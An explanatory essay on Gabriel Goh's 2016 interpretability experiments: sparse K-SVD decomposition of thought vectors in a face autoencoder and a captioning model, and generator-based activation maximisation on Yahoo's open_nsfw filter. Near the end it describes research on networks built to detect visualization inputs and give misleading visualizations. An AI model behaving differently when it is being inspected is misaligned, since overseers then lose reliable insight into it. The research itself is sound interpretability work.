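# Gabriel Goh's 2016 experiments: decoding thought vectors and generating images from Yahoo's open_nsfw

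## The two posts and the ideas they start from

In 2016 Gabriel Goh published two web posts about what goes on inside trained neural networks. He was then a doctoral student in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of some quantity, and his first paper in graduate school was about randomized optimization algorithms. In both posts he tried a technique on networks that other people had built and presented the results mostly as pictures.

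*Decoding The Thought Vector* concerns the lists of numbers that one part of a network passes to another. Goh wanted to know whether such a list, which people can't read directly, is a sum of a few simple pieces that a person could recognise, and whether one could recover those pieces from the numbers. *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* concerns a pornography filter that Yahoo had just released to the public. ("NSFW" is internet slang for "not safe for work".) Yahoo's engineers acknowledged in their documentation that defining such material is subjective. Goh wanted to know which images the filter would score highest and lowest in practice.

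According to the blog note *NSFW “dreams”* (2016), Yahoo released the filter in September 2016 and Goh, a PhD researcher, followed with his experiments in October. KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, October* ranked his post on the experiments first for the month on Reddit's machine learning forum, one place above a *Nature* paper from DeepMind. His post on thought vectors dates from the same year.

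Goh later joined OpenAI. According to *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed* (2026), he joined in 2019, worked early on in interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute) and convex optimization, then moved to image generation from the DALL-E models onward. The article also names him as leader of the GPT Image 2 team, but it is a promotional piece compiled with AI tools, so its details deserve some caution. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) is more reliable and credits him as Research Lead for the version of ChatGPT's image generator released in December 2025.

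### Activations, encoders and decoders

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units sit in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces any negative number with zero. A unit of that sort, with weights w and an offset b, turns the incoming numbers h into

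a = max(0, w · h + b).

This output is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit.

During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs are correct on a large set of examples. Nobody assigns a meaning to any unit, so the activation of unit 212 for a given photograph might be 0.73, and the people who built the network would not know what that number measures.

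Goh restricts himself to networks with a particular shape. An encoder turns the raw input x, say a photograph, into a vector z, which is typically shorter than the input. A decoder turns that vector into the output y:

z = enc(x),  y = dec(z).

An encoder and decoder form an autoencoder if the output y is meant to copy the input x. The same arrangement can caption photographs if the decoder produces words, or translate if the encoder takes sentences in one language and the decoder produces sentences in another.

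Everything the decoder gets about the photograph has to pass through z, the narrow vector in the middle. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so if z has room for only 200, the encoder can't simply copy the pixels into it. To produce good copies, training has to find weights that use those 200 numbers for whatever varies most between pictures, such as the tilt of a head or the colour of the hair, and discard fine detail. Goh rightly qualifies this argument with "at least in principle", because a bottleneck guarantees that some information is lost but not that the rest is arranged in a way a person can interpret.

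Goh used a variational autoencoder for his face experiment. Training this kind of autoencoder also pushes the vectors of all the images into a compact cloud around zero, so decoding a random point from the cloud gives a plausible new picture. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes another use that is more relevant here, which is editing a real photograph by encoding it, altering the vector, and decoding the result.

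Researchers had been calling z an embedding, a representational vector or a latent vector. Goh prefers "thought vector", a name he says Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, coined "in a stroke of marketing genius". The thought vector is just the vector the encoder passes to the decoder, and Goh's argument doesn't require networks to have thoughts.

### The smile vector

Some directions in the space of thought vectors correspond to properties that people recognise. Researchers had noticed something similar in word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Goh's example for images is the smile vector of Tom White, of the School of Design at Victoria University of Wellington. The vector is part of White's work on exploring such spaces, which he described in *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016).

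As Goh retells it, the recipe is short. Pick out by hand a few photographs of people smiling, run each through the encoder, and average the vectors:

s = (1/n) · (enc(x₁) + enc(x₂) + … + enc(xₙ)).

Differences between the photographs, such as one person's glasses or the dark wall behind another, largely cancel out in the average, but the smile remains because they all share it. If x is a new photograph of someone with a straight face, decoding enc(x) + s produces a smiling face. Goh also decodes s alone, which gives a generic, vaguely feminine face with an exaggerated toothy grin on a grey background. He takes the grey as a clue that the vector carries no information about background colour.

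One can also decode enc(x) + t·s for different values of t, which adds more or less of the vector, or subtracts it when t is negative. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* reproduces a row of pictures by White in which one face changes from smiling to sad in this way.

Goh's summary leaves out a step that earlier work had included. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) starts from a dataset in which every photograph has yes-or-no labels for things like eyeglasses and bangs. For each label it takes the mean vector of the images with the attribute and subtracts the mean vector of the images without it:

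v = mean(with) − mean(without).

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as being faces. Without it, the vector would presumably add an average face along with the smile.

Leaving out the subtraction does little harm in a variational autoencoder if the face vectors are centred on zero. In that case, the means of the two groups, weighted by their sizes, cancel. If a fraction p of the faces smile, mean(without) = −p/(1−p) · mean(with), so the difference between the two means is mean(with)/(1−p). This points in the same direction as mean(with) but is longer (twice as long if half the faces smile). The subtraction is needed in a network whose activations can never be negative, because its vectors can't be centred on zero.

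None of this would work directly on pixels. Averaging photographs of smiling people and laying the result over another portrait gives something like a double exposure. Adding a vector to an encoded image before decoding it changes the whole picture consistently. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, adding the vector for bangs gave each face new hair that matched the colour and texture of its existing hair. Because the same vector produced different pixels on different faces, this is good evidence that it represents bangs in general rather than a stored picture of them.

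There is weaker evidence that a direction stands for only one property. An average picks up anything that often accompanies the chosen property in the dataset. The same 2015 paper warns that its method will have trouble separating heavy makeup from lipstick, and it found that being a man was linked to having a mustache. The feminine look of Goh's decoded smile may well have a similar cause, if women smile more often than men in the photographs. White proposed correcting such biases by repeating examples of the rarer combinations until the groups balance. He also used attribute vectors as classifiers, which gives a way to measure how good they are. If a direction stands for smiling, how far each face's vector extends along it should separate the smiling faces from the others.

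Whichever recipe one follows, a person has to choose a property first, such as smiling, and then find smiling faces or use existing labels. The procedure can't uncover a property that nobody thought to look for, and it leaves the rest of the vector unexplained. For example, we learn very little from the smile direction about the vector for a photograph of a short-haired man in sunglasses.

Goh tried to close this gap. He reasoned that if some directions have meanings, the whole thought vector might be just a sum of such directions, with only a few of them present for any one image. He called the directions atoms and looked for them with K-SVD, an algorithm that works from the vectors alone, without a list of properties.

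### Scores and activation maximisation

Yahoo's filter needs a different approach because it has no decoder to turn its vectors back into pictures. It is a classifier network that takes an image x and outputs a single number between 0 and 1, the NSFW score D(x), where 1 means pornographic. Yahoo's engineers limited the filter to pornographic photographs and left out sketches, cartoons, text and graphic violence. Users have to choose the score above which they consider an image unacceptable.

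The filter's working definition of pornography exists only in its weights, which it learned from example images, and people can't work it out by reading the weights directly. Running a large collection of photographs through the filter and looking at the highest scorers would show only photographs already in the collection, and each would contain many things that didn't affect its score.

Activation maximisation is a way round this. One keeps the weights fixed, treats the image as the unknown, and searches for an image x that makes a chosen unit's activation a(x) as large as possible. Trying images at random would take forever. But since the network is a chain of ordinary arithmetic, calculus gives the answer to a very useful question: for each pixel, how much would the activation change if that pixel became slightly brighter? The full list of answers is the gradient, ∇a(x). Starting from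 some image, one takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, computes the gradient afresh at the new image, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∇a(x),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training a network uses the same calculus with the roles exchanged, since there the images stay fixed and the weights move. For a student of optimization this was familiar territory.

The best-known case is Deep Dream, which Google engineers made public in 2015. It usually starts from an ordinary photograph and changes the pixels to strengthen whatever activations are already present in some layer. For example, a cloud shaped faintly like a dog slightly activates units that respond to dogs. Each step along the gradient makes the cloud a little more dog-like, so the units respond more strongly, and after enough steps dog faces appear all over the sky. The pictures spread widely online as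 a kind of psychedelic art. They also show what the network responds to, and they contain so many animals because the training photographs were full of them.

Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements look like photographs, and many of the others can produce a very high activation while looking like static to a person. A search over raw pixels can therefore find an image that produces a high activation but is useless as an explanation. To address this, Goh borrowed a method from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the search through a second network called a generator. The generator G turns a short vector z into a more or less natural-looking image, and the search adjusts z instead of the pixels to maximize a(G(z)). In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Goh names this as the difference between his method and Deep Dream. His generator was trained on an unrelated set of natural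 images, and its random output looked mostly like abstract art and scored low on the filter. The search produced plainly pornographic images at one end of the scale and pastoral scenery at the other.

A generator does the same job as a decoder, so in both posts Goh changes a short vector and looks at the resulting picture. In both he also leaves the network under study as its builders trained it, so his techniques apply to existing networks, including ones whose builders gave no thought to whether anyone could read them. *Decoding The Thought Vector* contrasts this with InfoGAN and the β-VAE, two designs from the same period that try to get readable dimensions by changing how the network is trained. Goh needed a great many thought vectors to decompose them, and his procedure begins by gathering the data that the model was trained on. But he could search for inputs to Yahoo's filter without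 any of Yahoo's training images, using only a generator and gradients computed from the released weights.

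## Breaking a thought vector into a sum of a few atoms

In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh's example of a sum of atoms is a photograph of a short-haired man in sunglasses. With made-up weights, its thought vector might be

z ≈ 0.9 · man + 0.7 · short hair + 1.2 · sunglasses.

To write this for any image, put all N atoms side by side as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and list their weights in a second vector x:

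z ≈ Dx = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_N d_N.

Goh hypothesizes that almost all the entries of x are zero, so each image uses at most k atoms, where k is much smaller than N. He compares this to a tagging system in which the dictionary lists every available tag and each image has only a few. Each tag on an image also has a rating (its weight), but he thinks most of the information is in which tags are present. Arora and colleagues had already found sparse structure in word vectors, and Goh guessed that deeper networks have it too.

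### Why a vector can hold more atoms than it has dimensions

Addition normally destroys information. If two numbers add up to 7, they could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. Vectors can do better because atoms can point in different directions. Suppose every atom has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Then the dot product of an atom with the sum gives back exactly that atom's weight:

dᵢ · z = xᵢ.

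Unfortunately a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, so this caps the dictionary at n atoms. To fit more, the atoms have to overlap, and the dot product picks up an error:

dᵢ · z = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summing over all j other than i.

The extra sum is called interference. An atom that is absent from the image has xⱼ = 0, so it adds nothing to the interference. If a dictionary has 1,000 atoms and five are present, a test for an absent atom picks up five small errors instead of hundreds. If the overlaps are small enough, the five present atoms can still be told apart from the absent ones.

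The number of directions that are nearly at right angles, within a fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with the dimension n. A standard result in sparse recovery is that a vector needs only about k · log(N/k) dimensions, times a constant, for any k atoms out of N to be recoverable from their sum. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends mostly on k and only weakly on N, the size of the dictionary.

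This result shows what vectors can hold, but a trained network might not use them this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, later gave an example of networks that do. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three, but when they were rare, it stored more than two as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, but say it's very unclear how far their results generalize to real networks.

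### K-SVD

Goh starts with neither the atoms nor the weights. He has only the thought vectors, which he gets by running the model's training data through the encoder. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, and let X hold the unknown weights, with one column per example. In its standard form, the dictionary learning problem is

minimise ‖Z − DX‖² over D and X, with at most k nonzero entries in each column of X.

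The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries, so this is the total squared error of the reconstructions. By convention each atom has length 1, since otherwise one could double an atom and halve its weights without changing the reconstructions.

Finding D and X together is hard, but either is easier to find if the other is fixed. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, therefore alternates between them. *k-SVD for dictionary learning* (So, 2020) introduces the method through k-means, a common way to sort data into clusters. K-means represents each example by a single cluster centre, and alternates between assigning examples to centres and moving the centres. K-SVD can represent an example by several centres at once, with a different weight for each.

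**Finding the weights.** Fix the dictionary and take one thought vector z. Checking every combination of atoms would take far too long, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five atoms from 1,000. Goh's software, pyksvd, uses a shortcut called orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Set the remainder r equal to z.
2. Take the dot product of r with every atom, and select the atom for which it is largest, ignoring the sign.
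3. Refit the weights of all the atoms selected so far, to bring their sum as close as possible to z.
4. Let r be whatever is still unexplained, and go back to step 2 until there are k atoms or nothing is left.

The method refits the weights because the atoms overlap, so adding a new atom usually changes the best weights for the old ones. The method is greedy, meaning it never removes an atom it has added, even if the atom was a mistake.

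K-SVD then updates the atoms one at a time. For the atom that will end up meaning sunglasses, for example, it collects all the examples that use the atom and subtracts the contributions of every other atom (the hair, the lighting and so on) from their vectors. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the one direction that best fits all the remainders, along with the best weight for each example. This direction replaces the old atom. After updating every atom this way, K-SVD goes back to finding weights.

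Updating an atom can't increase the total error, but the greedy search for weights might, and the procedure can settle on a dictionary that isn't the best one. It works well on data that really consists of sparse sums. The tutorial *Sparse representation of signals with the K-SVD algorithm* tested it on artificial data with a known dictionary and, with a loose enough tolerance, counted at least 45 successes out of 50 in recovering that dictionary. Fifty random starting dictionaries also led to fairly similar errors.

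However, K-SVD returns a dictionary and at most k weights per example for any data, even data with no sparse structure, so obtaining a dictionary is not evidence for Goh's hypothesis. The evidence has to come from how well the sums reconstruct the vectors and what the atoms mean.

### An exact reconstruction from the wrong atoms

Even a perfect reconstruction can be misleading. For example, a two-dimensional space could have three atoms of length 1: "right" = (1, 0), "up" = (0, 1) and "slant" = (0.6, 0.8).

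Suppose the true content of a vector is 2 · slant, so z = (1.2, 1.6). The dot products are 1.2 with right, 1.6 with up and 2 with slant. Orthogonal matching pursuit correctly selects slant and gives it weight 2, leaving a residual of zero.

Now suppose the true content is right + up, so that z = (1, 1). The dot products are 1 with right, 1 with up and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 with slant. Slant isn't in the sum at all, so its 1.4 is pure interference, but it is the largest of the three and the algorithm selects it. The remainder is then (0.16, −0.12), which overlaps most with right. Refitting both weights gives

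1.25 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 · (1, 0) = (1, 1).

The error is zero and the reading is wrong. If slant stood for sunglasses, the algorithm would have reported sunglasses on a bare face.

A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help here. Any two of these atoms can produce (1, 1) exactly, so neither the error nor the number of atoms favours the true pair. The trouble is that the atoms overlap too much for a sum of two. A standard theorem makes this precise. Let μ be the largest dot product between two different atoms, ignoring the sign. If z is an exact sum of k atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit is certain to find the right ones whenever

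k < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

In the example, μ is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 1.125, so the guarantee covers single atoms but not pairs. If μ were 0.1, the right-hand side would be 5.5 and the guarantee would cover sums of up to five atoms. The limit is for the worst case, and in practice the algorithm often succeeds with numbers of atoms well above this limit.

Learning the dictionary as well makes the problem harder. In a blog post on a much faster version of K-SVD, Stanford AI Lab also relates the quality of the solution to how little the atoms overlap, and notes that sometimes no algorithm can recover the true atoms. Goh says his atoms need to be "different enough" but doesn't report how much they overlap.

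### The face experiment

Goh's first test used a variational autoencoder from *Discriminative Regularization for Generative Models* (Lamb, Dumoulin and Courville, 2016). It was trained on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, cropped to 64 by 64 pixels and labeled with facial attributes. Goh collected the thought vectors, ran K-SVD on them, and decoded the sparse sums to see which faces came out.

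Goh calls the reconstructions "pretty respectable" for most faces. He shows that the first few atoms give a fairly generic face, and later ones add the local details that make it recognisable. He likens this to the way an artist works. But the order follows at least partly from the method, because a search for the best reconstruction with very few atoms will choose those that reduce the error most. Many other sets of directions would also give a rough face first and details later, so this is only weak evidence that K-SVD found the network's own components.

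Goh added the atoms one at a time to existing faces, as White had done with the smile vector, and found atoms for the angle of the head, lighting, facial hair, accessories and facial expressions. He hadn't expected to find atoms for face shape, or a "whole slew" for the forehead and hair. A face atom's weight can be positive or negative, so one atom can cover two opposite changes, and Goh shows a different picture for each sign.

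He also ran the process in reverse, searching the training set for faces that contain a given atom. These searches found faces lit strongly from the front, people in sunglasses, and a group he labels fans of heavy metal music. Nobody had to collect examples of sunglasses first, which is the main advance over the smile vector.

These pictures are decent evidence that the decoder responds to the atoms in recognisable ways, but Goh doesn't show random directions for comparison. A variational autoencoder turns most points near its training vectors into plausible faces, so a step in a random direction would also produce a different plausible face, and a viewer might well find a name for the difference.

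Goh says his method, unlike InfoGAN and the β-VAE, needs "no special training". InfoGAN also trains its image generator to make images from which another network can work out some of the generator's input numbers. The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder that multiplies the pressure towards a compact cloud by a factor β. Both work on single dimensions of the vector, whereas Goh's atoms can point in any direction and outnumber the dimensions. According to Weights & Biases' *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, the β-VAE also produces worse reconstructions and may fail to separate the properties if β is too low or too high.

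"No special training" may not be quite true of the face model, though. Lamb and colleagues trained a classifier to predict CelebA's labels, which include eyeglasses, smiling, bangs and mustache. They then trained a version of their autoencoder to make each reconstruction match the original in the classifier's internal activations as well as in its pixels. The code for *Discriminative Regularization for Generative Models* can train the model with or without the classifier, and Goh doesn't say which version he used. If he used the one with the classifier, human labels had already pushed the network to preserve some of the properties he found. The labels can't directly explain the atoms for angle and lighting, because they include neither.

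### The caption experiment

Goh next tried *NeuralTalk2*, a program that writes captions for photographs. Its encoder is based on VGG-16, a network for recognising objects, and its decoder is a recurrent network that produces a sentence word by word. The program was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. The vector that the encoder passes to the decoder has 512 numbers by default.

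An atom now decodes into sentences instead of a face. The decoder assigns probabilities to many possible sentences, so Goh sampled a few for each atom and merged them into a branching diagram, with thicker branches for more likely words. He then named each atom himself and illustrated it with photographs whose vectors contain it.

One photograph shows a woman holding a dog in a kitchen, but the program's caption describes her as holding a cat. Goh's decomposition contains atoms for "dog", "woman at counter", "woman in front of cake" and, to his surprise, "holding a cat". He calls the caption an excellent synthesis of these and doesn't mention that the animal is wrong. The mistake may have come from the "holding a cat" atom, which combines the act of holding with a cat, even though the vector also contained an atom for a dog. If so, a single atom can represent things that often occur together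 in the training data, where a person would have expected two separate properties.

Another photograph shows toy Lego figures among computer equipment, but its caption mentions only the equipment. Goh found both a keyboard atom and a "skateboarder" atom in the thought vector, and he attributes the second to the figures. On this reading, the encoder registered the toys as little people on skateboards, and the decoder left them out because it couldn't fit skateboarders and a keyboard into one sentence. Similarly, the vector for a picture of a man in a suit with a knife contained atoms for a tie and for scissors, but the caption mentioned only the suit and tie.

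This is the most useful result in the post because it separates two possible causes of the same mistake, which would need different repairs. Another of Goh's experiments gives it some further support. When he mixed the vectors of two unrelated sentences, one sentence usually dominated the output, depending on the weights, instead of the two blending gradually. A more direct test would have been to remove the keyboard atom from the Lego picture's vector and see whether a skateboarder appeared in the caption, but he doesn't report trying this.

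Combining atoms by hand gave mixed results. Goh added an atom for statues to others, hoping to get a statue of a man on a snowboard, and got "a statue of a man riding a horse". He attributes this to the training data, which had no statues on snowboards, while a statue on a horse is a common sight. He sees "a kind of 'common sense'" in this, at the expense of creativity. The result also limits the comparison of atoms to tags, because the decoder isn't linear and the meaning of a sum depends on what the decoder does with it.

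Some atoms act as modifiers. One stands for "a group of", and a similar one seems able to count up to four. When Goh combined the counting atom with airplanes, the airplanes became knives. He writes that he doesn't understand why.

Unlike the face atoms, the caption atoms are largely unsigned, so nearly all the meaningful weights are positive and the atoms rarely cancel one another. Goh traces this to the encoder's final function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder only ever received vectors without negative entries, so training gave no meaning to the "dead space" of vectors that have them. K-SVD allows negative weights, and a few did appear, but they were small and Goh couldn't interpret them.

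### Measuring what the pictures leave open

Goh chose the examples in both experiments. For a photograph of people with umbrellas, he reports two meaningful atoms, "black and white picture" and "man with an umbrella", and says he left out two others with small weights because they were misclassifications. By his own judgment, then, at least half the atoms in that decomposition were wrong. He doesn't report how often this happened, the reconstruction error, or results for a control dictionary. Later work, such as *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, does include controls. That paper compares learned atoms with the network's individual units, with randomly drawn activations, and with the directions along which the data varies most, which it finds using an older method called principal component analysis.

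*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), which cites Goh's post, supplies some of the missing numbers for a similar case. The researchers trained an autoencoder to represent sentences as vectors of 500 numbers, then used K-SVD to learn 2,000 atoms. For each atom, they took the ten sentences with the highest weights and ten random sentences that used the atom, and measured how close in meaning the sentences within each group were. The scores below are for COCO's captions. Scores closer to zero mean more similar sentences, and random pairs of captions score −3.12.

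| Directions | Ten highest-weighted sentences | Ten random sentences that use the direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 500 original dimensions | −3.00 | −3.12 |
| K-SVD atoms, k = 100 | −3.08 | −3.11 |
| K-SVD atoms, k = 50 | −3.03 | −3.10 |
| K-SVD atoms, k = 20 | −2.88 | −3.08 |
| K-SVD atoms, k = 15 | −2.86 | −3.06 |

With 50 or 100 atoms per sentence, K-SVD's atoms were less coherent than the network's original dimensions. They became clearly more coherent only at 20 or fewer, which fits the argument that recovery needs very sparse weights. On a second dataset, of film dialogue, K-SVD never beat the original dimensions on this measure (−1.88 at best, against −1.85). The sparse vectors also lost information. When used to predict people's ratings of how related two sentences are, the original vectors gave a correlation of 0.61, and K-SVD's sparse vectors gave about 0.33.

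The researchers also built sparsity into the training of some of their autoencoders, the kind of special training Goh wanted to avoid. At k = 15, this did not change the top-ten score on the captions, but the score on the dialogue reached −1.76, better than with either K-SVD or the original dimensions.

The last column of the table is relevant to Goh's photographs of people with umbrellas and people in sunglasses. Even at k = 15, ten random sentences that used an atom were barely more alike than sentences drawn at random from the whole dataset. An atom can seem very clear from its strongest examples but also appear, at lower weights, in many others that have little to do with its name.

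## Generating images from Yahoo's pornography filter

When Yahoo released open_nsfw in September 2016, its engineers knew of no other open-source model for detecting pornographic images, according to The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!* The model is a residual network, a deep neural network in which each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. The engineers started from a standard 50-layer version and kept half the filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer. A layer's weights connect every filter in the previous layer to every filter in its own, so halving the filters in both layers leaves about a quarter of the weights. Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1* lists 5,944,514 parameters, which fit in 24 MB.

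According to Yahoo's documentation, *open nsfw*, the company first trained the network to recognize the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then trained the network further on images that editors had labelled as pornographic or suitable for work. Yahoo published the weights but withheld those images. The engineers suggest treating a score below 0.2 as probably safe and one above 0.8 as probably pornographic, but they don't guarantee accuracy.

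Ryan Compton had examined a similar filter in April 2016 at Clarifai, an image-recognition company. In *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity*, he covered one patch of a real photograph at a time and recorded the score. A drop in the score meant that the covered patch had contributed to it. The resulting maps were blurry, so he also traced activations back through the layers to the pixels behind them. This showed that the filter had learned to treat red lips and navels as signs of pornography, probably because the safe training pictures contained too few of them. Clarifai's 428,271 test images had the same shortage, so measuring accuracy on them would never have revealed the problem.

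Compton's method needs a starting photograph and can only find things that are in it. Goh wanted the filter's weights to determine the whole picture.

### Searching through a generator

Goh took his method from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Their generator had learned to redraw photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an object-recognition network. Its input is therefore a list of numbers, the code z, and its output is an image G(z). The search works like this:

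1. Choose a starting code z and let the generator draw x = G(z).
2. Feed x to the classifier and read off the activation a(x) of the chosen neuron.
3. Compute the gradient for the pixels, then carry it back through the generator to the code: ∇a(G(z)) = Jᵀ ∇a(x). Here J is a table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes.
4. Move the code a small step along this gradient, put any number that has left its permitted range back at the nearest limit, and return to step 1 with the new code.

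The weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues based the permitted ranges on activations from real photographs, with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of three standard deviations. They also subtracted a small penalty, 0.005 · ‖z‖, to discourage large codes. A generator can produce nonsense from a code unlike any used in its training, and the researchers found that the limits improved the images substantially.

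Goh describes his generator's training images as natural images unrelated to the filter. This isn't quite right if he used the same generator as Nguyen's team, as he probably did, because that generator was trained on ImageNet, and so was Yahoo's network in its first stage of training. The filter's design also made it a difficult target. Nguyen's team got their best images from networks with the same design as CaffeNet, and image quality fell as designs differed more from it, with a residual network among the harder cases. This mismatch may explain some of the strangeness of Goh's pictures.

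When Goh maximised the score, he got pornographic images that Gizmodo Australia described, in cruder words, as mostly penises. Random images from the generator scored slightly above zero, though one might expect almost any image without pornography to score zero. This left Goh some room to lower the score, and the images he got by doing so show hills, streams and pleasant scenery.

Goh thinks the scenery is "likely an artifact" of the safe images in the training set. That's plausible, but it could also result from how the classifier separates the two groups. It gives the lowest scores to images with the features it least associates with pornography, even if those features are uncommon among the safe images. Landscapes could therefore score lowest even if the safe images were mostly office portraits and pictures of food. Goh couldn't tell which explanation was right without Yahoo's training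 images.

### The two neurons behind the score

The score comes from two output neurons. Call their activations n, for "not safe", and s, for "safe". A function called softmax turns them into the score D (which has nothing to do with the dictionary D of the thought-vector post):

D = eⁿ / (eⁿ + eˢ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(n − s)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by eⁿ gives the second form, which shows that the score depends only on the difference n − s. Suppose one image gives (n, s) = (10, 3) and another gives (2, −5). The difference is 7 in both cases, so both images score about 0.999, even though the "not safe" neuron responds far more strongly to the first.

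A search for a high score can therefore succeed by lowering s instead of raising n. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) discuss this problem for classifiers in general and report better-looking images when they maximise a neuron's activation before the softmax. They add that a strong generator can make the final probability a reasonable target.

Goh next tried to excite both neurons at once. One still dominated, though the other contributed enough to give the images a very different character. Nguyen's team had the same problem with pairs of object neurons. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the search produces a pepper and no candle. They fixed this by penalising the difference between the two activations. In Yahoo's filter, equal activations would just give a score of 0.5.

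Goh calls the two neurons independent and compares them to two experts whose opinions the softmax combines. The usual way of training such a network makes this doubtful. Let y be 1 for a pornographic training image and 0 for a safe one. The gradients of the standard loss function are

∂L/∂n = D − y,  ∂L/∂s = y − D,

so every training image pushes the two neurons by equal amounts in opposite directions. The sum of their weights stays where it started, or shrinks towards zero if training also penalises large weights. If Yahoo trained the filter this way, s is roughly −n plus a remainder left over from the random starting weights. A pair like (10, 3) would then be unusual, and a search that pushes n and s up together would mostly be exploring the remainder. The strange images from this experiment would say very little about what the filter had learned.

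### Adding a scene classifier

Goh also combined the filter with places-CNN, a network from MIT that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as "marketplace" or "abbey". He searched for images that scored well on a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs, with a further adjustment that he explains only in his code. For each of eight scenes, he shows five images labelled "SFW" and five labelled "NSFW", each with the filter's score.

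| Scene | Scores of the "SFW" images | Scores of the "NSFW" images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beach | 0.007, 0.04, 0.008, 0.01, 0.008 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Canyon | 0.008, 0.0001, 0.02, 0.008, 0.02 | 1, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 |
| Desert | 0.06, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Tower | 0.1, 0.4, 0.0008, 0.004, 0.0007 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Volcano | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.004 | 0.9, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |

Across all eight scenes, 38 of the 40 "NSFW" images score above Yahoo's suggested threshold of 0.8, and 36 of the 40 "SFW" images score below 0.2. Three of the other four "SFW" images are deserts, one of which scores 0.9.

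The meaning of the desert images' scores depends on the goal of the search for the "SFW" images, which Goh doesn't explain. If the goal was to lower the NSFW score, the search failed on these three. If it was only to produce a convincing desert, the scores would mean that the filter responds to something in desert scenery itself. Smooth, sand-coloured curves are an obvious candidate, since Compton found that crops full of skin tended to score high on Clarifai's filter. Running ordinary photographs of dunes through the filter would have helped to settle the question.

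Goh was most interested in the subtler images in the "NSFW" group, which look innocent until the viewer notices the sexual shapes, and then it "becomes impossible to unsee" them. He distinguishes them from adversarial examples, which are images with changes that fool a network but mean nothing to a person. He argues that the sexual content in his images really is present, in the shape of a rock or a tower. He titles this part of the post "Synthesizing Pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The same tendency is a weakness in the evidence, because Goh knew what the search was for, chose his favourite results and showed them under a label. People who didn't know where the pictures came from might not have seen anything sexual in them.

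### How much the generator contributes

In *Feature Visualization*, published a year after Goh's post, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised the main objection to Nguyen's method. They rank methods by how tightly each restricts the image. With no restriction, the search finds noise that excites the neuron. With a learned generator, it finds the most realistic pictures, but a viewer may not be able to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. If nearly all the boats in a generator's training images are on water, it will probably add water to any boat, whether or not the classifier responds to water.

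Nguyen and colleagues had anticipated this and tested it. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of image and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images had shuffled quarters for one classifier, swapped colour channels for another and blurring for the third. They then searched for images with the same generator as before. Neurons trained on the altered classes gave shuffled objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while neurons trained on the ordinary classes often gave normal-looking pictures. So the generator doesn't make everything look like a natural photograph. It could still add smaller things, like the water under the boat, that this test wouldn't detect.

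A learned generator also has practical advantages. *Feature Visualization* warns that less restricted images are less connected to how a network behaves in real use. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that a strong image prior makes it possible to probe a network whose training set is unavailable, as open_nsfw's was to Goh.

Goh's results include a useful control, though he doesn't present it as one. The same generator produced abstract art from random codes, pornographic imagery when he maximised the filter's score and landscapes when he minimised it, so the differences must come largely from the filter. This is good evidence that the filter's weights contain information about genitals and that it scores scenery very low. The features the pictures share, such as their textures and painterly look, could easily come from the generator.

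It's much harder to infer from the generated images how the filter handles real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how they process real photographs. They added a small circuit to an image classifier that detects whether the input is a natural image or a synthetic visualization, and passes on a different signal in each case. A neuron that responds to feathers in real photographs then produces a visualization of a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

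Yahoo had no reason to tamper with its filter like this. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks and found that visualizations and natural images activate largely different units. They used the standard method from *Feature Visualization*, which has no generator, so their numbers don't apply directly to Goh's pictures. A generator should make the images more natural and might reduce this difference, though Goh's pictures are still half-abstract and don't look much like photographs.

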